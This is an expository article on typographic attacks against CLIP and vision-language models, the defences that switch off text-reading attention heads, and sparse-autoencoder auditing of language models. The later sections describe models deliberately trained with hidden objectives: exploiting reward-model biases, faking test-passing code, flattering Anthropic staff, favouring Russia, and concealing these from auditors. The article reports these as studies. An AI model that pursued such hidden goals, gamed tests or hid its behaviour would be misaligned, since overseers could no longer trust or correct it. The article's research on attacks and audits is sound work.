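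Two instructions tested against typographic attacks did not reliably protect models, although a better instruction might be enough if the language model is largely responsible. Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, which left the models about as vulnerable as before. The reasoning prompt from *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, shown in the table above, helped four of the six models by 6 to 15 points but made the other two worse, including Qwen3-VL, the newest. It also doubled the time a model needs to answer and made most of the models worse at questions about text.

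Users can also prompt the encoder itself if it was designed to accept instructions. In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026), ordinary models classified only 48% of ImageNet photographs correctly when a sticker in the middle named another class. An encoder that takes instructions did significantly better with the prompt "Ignoring text, what is the object?" This only works if the user knows in advance that the text is irrelevant, which isn't true for a self-driving car that has to read speed limit signs.

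### The newest models tested

None of these benchmarks has results for a leading model from late 2026. Liu and colleagues' study appeared in July 2026, but the models in it date from 2025. The strongest commercial models tested on SCAM are older, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.

Newer models can still be vulnerable to typographic attacks, despite GPT-4o's 97%. Qwen3-VL is more than a year newer than that version of GPT-4o, but it lost 24 points on RIO-Bench, where the added words are often related to the object. Waseda and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, so we don't know how GPT-4o would do on the harder questions.

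## Removing the typographic weakness from CLIP

Repairing CLIP is a harder test of how well the mechanism is understood than attacking it, because an attack needs only one word that works, while a repair has to stop most words without making the model worse at everything else. Since 2025, several studies have tried to repair CLIP by finding the parts that carry information about writing in an image and switching them off.

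These studies all used vision transformers rather than RN50x4, the convolutional model in which Goh and colleagues found the finance neuron, and most of them switched off attention heads rather than neurons. Their results are evidence about whether CLIP processes writing through a separate pathway, but the studies didn't test the multimodal neurons described in 2021.

### Attention heads and the class token

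A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a vector, called a token. It adds one more vector, the class token, which doesn't belong to any patch. After the last layer, CLIP computes the image embedding from the class token alone, so writing in the image can affect the classification only if information about it reaches that token.

Tokens exchange information only through attention heads, since the rest of each layer processes every token separately. ViT-B, the smallest encoder in these studies, has 144 heads. For the class token, each head computes

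$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $v_j$ is what the head extracts from token $j$ and $a_j$ is the attention weight it gives that token. The head then adds a transformed version of $o$ to the class token. If only a few heads carry writing from the patches to the class token, switching those heads off should make CLIP ignore the writing and leave most of its other abilities intact.

### Dyslexify

To find such heads, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs that contained little text and added writing at the bottom centre, so they knew which patches it covered. They scored each head by the share of its attention that fell on those patches:

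$$T = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} a_t(x)}{\sum_{t} a_t(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs over the photographs and $t$ over the patches, so the score excludes the class token's attention to itself. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network, where information about the written word also appears.

A high score doesn't show that a head is safe to remove. Dyslexify, the defence that Hufe and colleagues built on these scores, therefore tests the heads one at a time:

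1. Rank all the heads by $T$ and start with the highest.
2. Switch the head off, together with any already chosen, and measure accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, both with and without a wrong class name written on them.
3. If accuracy on the photographs with writing doesn't improve, skip this head. Stop after ten skips in a row.
4. If it does improve, keep the head switched off. But stop if accuracy on ordinary photographs would fall a full percentage point below the original model's.

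This procedure selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 29 of the 288 in ViT-L, the largest share in any of the five encoders. Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. The head still sends information to the patch tokens.

On the three older sets of typographic attacks, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the encoder and the set. On ImageNet photographs with typed class names, it rose by 17 to 22 points, recovering 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the writing. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by less than a point. The largest drop on any ordinary test was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on types of aircraft. The researchers chose the heads using ImageNet classes, but accuracy also rose by 20 to 29 points on photographs of food with the name of the wrong dish written on them, so the choice isn't specific to those classes.

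They also varied the attention of the chosen heads instead of removing them. CLIP chose the written class less often as they moved more attention from the patches to the class token itself. This is good causal evidence that these heads carry information about the written text.

The ability to read text helps little with some tasks, such as classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Hufe and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that does this. On one dataset, adding a misleading label to the photographs reduced its accuracy from 84% to 62%, and Dyslexify restored it to 81%.

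### What a head passes on

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) object to Dyslexify on the grounds that a head might attend to writing without passing on anything about it. They therefore examine each head's output instead of only its attention. They use a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each head in the last fifth of the layers gets its own dictionary, so every feature belongs to one head.

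They then score the features in two ways. The Clarity Score of a feature $c$ measures how similar the images that activate it are:

$$\text{CS}(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(u_i, u_j)$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the CLIP embeddings of those images. A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because its images all show cats. A feature for lettering activates on product labels, watermarks and book covers, which have little else in common, so its score is low. The score requires no class labels and no added text.

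But CLIP's typographic weakness can spoil this measurement. When the researchers labeled the scoring images with words from a set of only five, CLIP gave images with the same word similar embeddings, and the lettering features no longer stood out. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, solved the problem.

The Text Attribution Score measures whether a feature gets its activation from patches with writing. Let $g_j$ be how strongly $v_j$ points in the feature's direction, and $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$ the head's total contribution to the feature. If $s_j$ is the raw score that the head converts into the weight $a_j$, then

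$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

This is positive when patch $j$ supports the feature more than the weighted average does. For a set of patches $M$, the score is the average of the positive values, and the normalised version compares patches with and without writing:

$$\text{TAS}(M) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \max\!\left(0, \frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j}\right), \qquad \text{nTAS} = \frac{\text{TAS}(\text{text})}{\text{TAS}(\text{text}) + \text{TAS}(\text{rest})}$$

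To see how this differs from Dyslexify's score, suppose an image has two patches, and a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the one with writing and 0.6 to the one without. Dyslexify's score is 0.4 whatever the head extracts. If $g$ is 5 for the patch with writing and 0 for the other, then $b = 2$, only the patch with writing has a positive value, and nTAS is 1. If $g$ is 2 for the patch with writing and 3 for the other, then $b = 2.6$, only the other patch has a positive value, and nTAS is 0.

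A head's score is the average over its features. Liu and colleagues select the heads with unusually low Clarity Scores or unusually high nTAS for their layer, and make the class token attend only to itself in those heads. This blocks information from every patch, not just those with writing, so the class token also loses anything else these heads carried.

### How large the gain is

The largest improvement in accuracy across five sizes of CLIP encoder and four benchmarks was 46.9 percentage points. It came from ViT-H on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%.

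That is the best of 20 combinations of encoder and benchmark, and the starting score was unusually low. Hufe and colleagues' results imply that the same encoder scored about 46% on this set without a defence. The two starting scores probably differ because of the choice of photographs, since Liu and colleagues describe the set as having 171 images, not 180. Averaged over the five encoders, selecting by Clarity Score gained 37 points on this set and between 15 and 18 on the other three.

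The reported loss of up to 1% on ordinary photographs is also an average. With the same selection, the largest encoder, ViT-bigG, lost 3.3 points.

To reduce this loss, the researchers added a version that switches a head off only when it responds unusually strongly. They measure the size $\varphi$ of each selected head's contribution to the class token on images without text, which gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. For a new image, the head is switched off only if

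$$\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

with the threshold $\theta$ tuned separately for each encoder. With selection by Clarity Score, the average loss on ordinary photographs fell from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and ViT-bigG's from 3.3 to 0.4. Average accuracy under attack fell by between half a point and six points, depending on the benchmark.

Switching off heads at random doesn't work. For each encoder, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the selected set. On average, switching these off lowered accuracy under attack in three of the five encoders and never raised it by more than 8 points. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 4 to 12 points. The selected heads beat even the best random set in every encoder, though by only 0.2 points for ViT-bigG.

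It is less clear whether the dictionaries matter. Ranking heads by a similar gradient measure, without any dictionary, predicted the effect of switching off each head at least as well as nTAS did. Liu and colleagues' other 2026 study, which tested the same five encoder sizes, still got good results after replacing the dictionary features with random directions. Finding the heads took less than a minute per encoder. So the repair depends on finding the right heads, but apparently not on having features a person can interpret. The exception is selection by Clarity Score, which worked much less well when one dictionary covered all the heads in a layer.

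Scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B, and a similar one in ViT-H. The nTAS score therefore identifies heads that respond to lettering in general. It doesn't show where CLIP connects a word with the object it names. Goh and colleagues attributed that connection to multimodal neurons.

### Defences that do not locate the mechanism

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed the text input and left the image encoder as it was. They trained a vector that goes in front of the class name, as if it were an extra word, so that images with misleading writing still match the right class. A second training term keeps the meaning of the class names intact. With this term, average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.9%, compared with 55.4% without it. The prefix can't protect a linear probe,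 which doesn't use the text encoder.

Materzyńska and colleagues instead learned a projection, a matrix that transforms CLIP's output to separate what an image shows from what is written in it. PAINT fine-tuned CLIP on artificial attacks and then averaged the new weights with the old ones. Neither method appears in the comparison below.

Liu and colleagues ran Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify and their own random-direction method on the same five encoders and the same benchmarks. The figures are accuracy in per cent, averaged over the encoders. The figure for undefended encoders on ordinary photographs comes from their study with dictionaries.

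| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | ImageNet with realistic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, heads chosen on a small sample | 81.3 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| Dyslexify, as originally reported | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | Not tested |
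| Heads chosen with random directions | 81.0 | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

Locating the heads helps, but Defense-Prefix achieves more than half of the best method's gain on every benchmark without any knowledge of the mechanism. It works less well on large encoders. On the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, it raised ViT-B's accuracy from 52% to 84%, but ViT-bigG's only from 48% to 50%.

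In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) worked with features instead of heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on the last layer of a ViT-B with larger patches, and compared each feature's average activation on images with and without added writing. They then suppressed the features that were much more active on images with added writing, along with others that pointed in similar directions, 495 in all. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

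| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

The two defences are roughly equal. Joseph and colleagues describe their result on PAINT as better than the previous best, but their one-point lead amounts to about one photograph in a set of 110. The defences are easy to combine because one changes only the text side and the other only the image side, but combining them clearly helped on just one set.

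A simpler defense relies only on knowing that CLIP responds to text in images. At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues used a program to find text in each image, blurred that text, and gave the result to the unmodified CLIP. On ImageNet photographs with typed class names, this method was 2 to 11 points more accurate than Dyslexify for every encoder. It changed accuracy on ordinary photographs by no more than 0.3 points.

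Dyslexify argues that blurring requires running an extra program on every image, whereas its own method changes the model once and adds no computation after that. It adds that blurring doesn't help explain why CLIP fails, which matters to a researcher but not to someone who only wants protection. Text detectors easily find typed words in standard fonts, but nobody has reported comparing the two methods on handwritten notes, where a detector might miss more.

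For vision-language models, editing the image looks much more promising than Liu and colleagues' method of switching off heads, which barely helped these models. In Gemma 3 12B, switching off random heads did about as well as switching off the selected ones, except on the hardest questions. The method in *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) treats the model as a black box. It finds the text likely to affect the answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts, and checks whether the model gives the same answer for both edited images. Lu and colleagues report a recovery rate of 68% to 75%, presumably the share of misled answers that the method corrects, and a harm rate of about 1% or less.

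### The cost in reading ability

A model that ignores misleading words will probably ignore useful ones too. Hufe and colleagues measured this by having CLIP match pictures of words with a short list of candidates. After Dyslexify, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 56% to 25%, and ViT-bigG's from 75% to 54%. They accept this loss and recommend the altered models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

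That is a reasonable answer for skin lesions, but not for sorting photographs of shops or packaged food, where the writing may be the best evidence of what the picture shows. Few photographs in ordinary benchmarks need reading, so a loss of less than one point on ImageNet is weak evidence that a repaired model is as useful as before.

Switching heads off only when they respond strongly doesn't solve this problem. The heads respond to both helpful and misleading lettering, so a correct shop sign can trigger the defence just as a false label can. Liu and colleagues did not measure the effect on reading. Since the change is easy to undo, it is more practical to keep the original model as well and use it for tasks that involve reading. Someone still has to decide in advance which tasks those are.

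### An attacker who knows about the defence

Researchers usually test a defence against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs knowing how the defence works. Hufe and colleagues did not, arguing that it isn't feasible because typographic attacks are not differentiable. This means an attacker can't use gradients to find a more effective word or font.

This is a weak reason, because an attacker doesn't need gradients. Goh and colleagues found several of their attack words by trying a list of class names, and anyone with a copy of the repaired model could try thousands of words, fonts, sizes and positions. Such a search could succeed. With the random-direction method, ViT-H still chose the written word on 14% of the RTA-100 photographs, down from 42%, even though nobody had designed those attacks to beat the defence.

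Liu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks either, but they say which ones might work. Changing the wording or the font probably won't get past the defence, because the selected heads respond to scrambled letters almost as they do to words. Heavily distorted, very faint or handwritten text might get past it, and so might attacks that work through heads the method didn't select. Handwriting seems the least worrying of these, because the defence already works fairly well on photographs of handwritten notes. Against the version with a threshold, an attacker could also look for writing that misleads CLIP while keeping every selected head's response just below its threshold.

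## Finding flaws in language models from their internal features

The broadest version of claim (5) is that people can find flaws in language models the way Carter and colleagues found the baseball patch. The image attacks were easy for four reasons: a person could recognise the feature on sight, the path from the feature to the class score was nearly linear, anyone could make the input, and anyone could see the error. Of these, only the ease of making the input clearly carries over to language models.

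### Features without pictures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Its features have no natural picture, so researchers read passages that activate them instead. They often use features from a sparse autoencoder rather than single neurons. The autoencoder approximates an activation vector $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

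where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and all but a few of the $f_i$ are zero.

Neuronpedia, a website that displays such features, describes one in Google's small model Gemma 2 2B as "references to the Bible and its scriptures". The tokens whose scores the feature raises most include "Bible" and "scripture". Most people would recognise this subject as quickly as a picture of a baseball. But Neuronpedia also describes the references as emphasising the authority of scripture and its relevance today, which nothing in the list of tokens supports.

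Many features are less clear. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind note that the features active on an arbitrary sentence don't seem to match crisp explanations. The dictionary may also be incomplete. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data with known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it recovered only 9% of them. That figure may not carry over to real models, but people can't find a flaw by looking at a feature that is missing from the dictionary.

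### From a feature to a behaviour

The last step of a language model is nearly linear, as in an image classifier. If $u_w$ is the weight vector for token $w$, feature $i$ adds about $f_i\,(u_w \cdot d_i)$ to that token's score. This approximation omits a rescaling step and the feature's effects through later layers.

This may be enough for a one-word answer, but the flaws that worry people most rarely come down to one token. A model that flatters its users does it over whole paragraphs, and every token it outputs becomes part of the input for the next one. So researchers usually find out what a feature or direction does to behaviour by changing the activations and reading what the model writes.

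In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) added a direction that was supposed to make models more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigation to pursue false leads.

### Easy to type, hard to notice

The third condition holds even better for text than for images, because anyone can type a sentence. But the right sentence can be hard to think of. For example, one of the models in *AuditBench* gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and behaves normally with everyone else. A tester could trigger this behavior by claiming to work at Anthropic, but would have no particular reason to make that claim.

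The error is also much harder to see in a language model than in CLIP. One photograph is enough to show that CLIP has called an apple an iPod. Another *AuditBench* model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, but a single favourable reply isn't proof of this because an ordinary model might have written it too. If an ordinary model gave such replies 10% of the time and the suspect model 20%, a tester would need about 200 replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

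Findings from internal features could be more useful for language models than for image models, since they might help a tester choose which conversations to try. They are also harder to confirm, and a tester who already expects a bias may see it in replies that are merely polite.

### The auditing experiment

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a language model with a hidden objective and asked them to find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe how the company had made the model. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's replies during training as a stand-in for human judgement. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes instead of doing what people want. The training had three stages:

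1. The model learned from synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for replies that recommend films.
2. Further training rewarded it for acting on most of these biases. The researchers held a few back, to test whether it would go on to exploit biases it had only read about.
3. A last round of training taught it not to reveal the objective.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Unlike Carter and colleagues when they made their atlas, the teams knew they were looking for something. An internal feature could still suggest what the objective was, but the teams got the idea that the model had one from the design of the game.

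The sparse autoencoder's contribution is harder to judge. The original audit used one trained on the synthetic documents, so it was more likely than an ordinary one to contain a feature for their subject. Auditors could also uncover the secret without looking at activations. When the model continued a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, instead of chatting, 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the biases. At that rate, 20 attempts have about a 91% chance of producing at least one revealing text, though the auditor still has to recognise it among the rest.

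Searching the training data by meaning instead of by exact words also worked well. Sam Marks, the first author of the original study, calls this "a good baseline" and says it lowered his estimate of how often interpretability is needed. The search requires the training data, which a model's developer has but an outside auditor usually doesn't.

Anthropic later had agents based on language models play the same game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and look at its features found the objective in 13% of runs. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic considers both the interpretability tools and the data search key to winning. However, it had used the game while developing the agents.

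One of Anthropic's example transcripts follows the same steps as the baseball attack. The agent looked at the model's internals, guessed that the model recommends bottled water too often, and confirmed the guess by testing. However, Anthropic chose the transcript to show an agent succeeding, and researchers had planted the behaviour in the model for an auditor to find.

The replication used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. After the model was trained not to confess, asking it for plain-text continuations no longer revealed anything. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues then summed each sparse-autoencoder feature's activation at the start of the assistant's replies and examined the 20 with the highest totals. Feature 30277, one of these, was active wherever the model acted on a bias, for example when it added an unnecessary decimal place or told the user to vote. It was also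 active on the synthetic documents.

This is striking because these biases have nothing in common except the documents that describe them. But the researchers already knew about the biases when they looked. In the unaltered Llama, the same feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor who saw only that description would have had little reason to think of reward models. The researchers say they aren't sure the feature would have helped an auditing team.

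### Fifty-six planted behaviours

Testing tools on a single hidden objective can't show which ones work in general, so *AuditBench* uses 14 hidden behaviours. Each was planted in Llama 3.3 70B twice, once by training on example conversations and once by training on documents that describe the behaviour. Separate copies of each resulting model then went through two kinds of training against confession, which makes 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

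| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuations of prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the model under study, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Replies whose first words a helper model supplied | 51.6% |
| Saved conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

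Only the last of these tools changes the model's activations. The other internal tools did better than honesty steering, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. On the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

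Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, where a model trained on documents expressed scepticism whenever a conversation turned to specific laws on AI. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became obvious. A gap that large in the tool's favour would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues picked this example from 56 models and several tools. With each of two tools that use a helper model, the agent found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

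Another model faked solutions to programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed a related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents mostly responded with generic questions about coding and didn't find the flaw. They needed to get from the feature to a guess about the model's behavior, much as Carter and colleagues did when they saw a reddish icon in the shark atlas and thought of trying a baseball.

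The agents used the autoencoder to look at features that were active on 50 general questions, which probably also limited what they could find. A feature that responds only when the user claims to work at Anthropic would stay inactive on such questions, and none of the internal tools helped with the model that reacted to this claim. An activation atlas has the same limit, since it shows only what its sample of photographs activated.

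*AuditBench* is still an imperfect test of interpretability. A person might make better use of the features than a small language model does. The autoencoder was trained on the ordinary Llama, so it may have had no feature for something a model acquired in later training. On the other hand, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues suspect that narrow training of this kind leaves unusually clear traces, which would make their models easier to inspect than models with natural flaws.

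### Flaws nobody planted

Some language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a research organisation, reported that some of the neurons active during this mistake respond to Bible verses or dates. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September. Switching such neurons off made the correct answer more likely, so they seem to have contributed to the mistake. People already knew about the mistake from using the models, but the explanation could still lead to new predictions, such as that the mistake becomes more common after a conversation about scripture and less common when the numbers are prices.

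Smith and colleagues used a language model's sparse-autoencoder features to find an unplanted flaw in their data, rather than in the model. They were training classifiers on the model's activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and had taken the two kinds from different collections. The features showed that the collections also differed in formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. A classifier could have learned to detect the bracket instead of the harm, much as an older classifier had learned to detect the copyright tag on horse photographs. The team corrected the formatting.

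They think they could have found this without an autoencoder, given more time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) supports this view, since simpler methods detected misleading correlations and poor data about as well as autoencoders did.

| Case | What came first | Planted? | What inspection did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much bottled water | An internal finding | Yes | Suggested the flaw |
| Scepticism about AI laws | Internal features | Yes | Suggested the flaw |
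| Feature 30277 | A list of known biases | Yes | Explained the flaw |
| 9.11 and 9.8 | Wrong answers | No | Explained the flaw |
| Brackets in the data | Internal features | No | Suggested the flaw |

None of these is a clear case of refinement. The four-team experiment comes closest, because the auditors knew that an objective existed and had to find out what it was.

In Anthropic's work on the Claude 4 models, an agent held hundreds of parallel conversations with the models and found behaviours described in their published assessment. One was a state Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss", which nobody had planted in the model.

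### The case for looking inside

A test can only reveal what the tester thought to include. Someone who inspects a network's features without a particular question in mind may find something that nobody would have put in a test, and the baseball is the standard example. Chris Olah, who co-wrote both the atlas study and the study of CLIP's neurons, is closely associated with this view. On this view, a tool can be worth having even if it usually finds less than ordinary testing, provided it sometimes finds what testing misses. What matters is the number of flaws that inspection reveals and behavioural tests don't, which a comparison of average success rates doesn't measure.

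*AuditBench* shows how much the two measures can differ, though neither tool in this example looks at activations. On average, the agent did worse with the saved conversations than with chat alone. But in 41 of 64 runs with the saved conversations, it identified a model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, compared with 17 with chat alone. The sparse autoencoder has no comparable success, since other tools were more reliable even on its best case.

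Marks estimates that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He puts more weight on problems that people already suspect but can't isolate with data. For example, a model that reports what it believes and a model that reports what its human judge believes will give the same answers whenever the two beliefs agree. If nobody can collect cases where the beliefs differ, people can't tell the two models apart by their behaviour, but they might be able to by looking at the models' internal features. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* likewise argues that interpretability should aim at problems that can't be defined by a model's inputs and outputs.

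Marks's own demonstration used a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. It removed the classifier's reliance on gender without labelled examples that isolated gender. The task turned out to be easier than Marks had thought, since deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. He says this makes him less confident that the method will succeed on harder problems, but he still thinks the conceptual argument holds.

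### The case for baselines

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2023 that interpretability tools had found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. They also pointed out that someone who already has a suitable dataset may learn as much from how the network handles it as from these tools. In response, they built a benchmark of planted flaws, which they describe as one source of evidence but not a sufficient one.

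Researchers can't answer this criticism with showcase examples, because they choose them after seeing which ones work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions three promising applications, including one that identified undesirable features in a model of human preferences. It notes that each study examines a single example and that the baselines vary in rigour.

In 2024 Stephen Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next report on sparse autoencoders might contain, with a probability for each. The prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces the list. He gave 95% to experiments that turn a few interpretable features up or down, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of something useful. Neither would have shown that the method can compete with others in practice. He gave only 5% to finding and fixing a new bug that the autoencoder's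 training data did not contain.

The Google DeepMind team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They chose a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, which was to recognise harmful requests, including ones worded differently from those in the training data. A linear probe on all the activations was almost perfect on both kinds of request, while a classifier that used only a few autoencoder features did nearly as well on familiar requests but worse on new ones. This was surprising because the classifier with few features had seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders, citing this result and negative results from other groups.

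Marks objects that even a perfect list of a model's features might not have outperformed a linear probe. A probe learns from labeled examples of the concept researchers care about, whereas an autoencoder receives no labels and finds whatever structure the activations have. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* concedes that the negative results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features, but adds that autoencoders are then much less useful for practical tasks.

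### Evidence that could change minds

The two sides disagree less about discovery than their general statements suggest. Smith and colleagues still expect sparse autoencoders to help investigate mysterious failures, and Marks is happy to treat the autoencoders as a sophisticated form of clustering. He also accepts that when a simple baseline matches an interpretability method, the task was less impressive than it looked, and that tasks where interpretability beats such baselines are rarer than he had believed.

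For the DeepMind team, the best result would be a sparse autoencoder that beats a well-built baseline on a practical task. They would also count it as a success if one came close to the baseline while working in a substantially different way. Casper's list sets a harder standard, which is to find and fix a new bug. A single success of either kind might still be weak evidence about the method in general. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that if a framework has had no uses after a reasonable time, its elegance is a poor reason to expect any, and that several separate applications are better evidence.

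People who value inspection because it reveals unexpected flaws would need different evidence. They could inspect a new model before anyone tests it and list the flaws they suspect from its features, while an equally skilled group spends the same number of hours with only the model's inputs and outputs. Both lists would then go through the same behavioural tests. If the inspectors repeatedly found real flaws that the other group had missed, the DeepMind team would have the practical advantage it was looking for. If that never happened across many models, the baseball patch would look like a poor guide to what inspection can do for language models.
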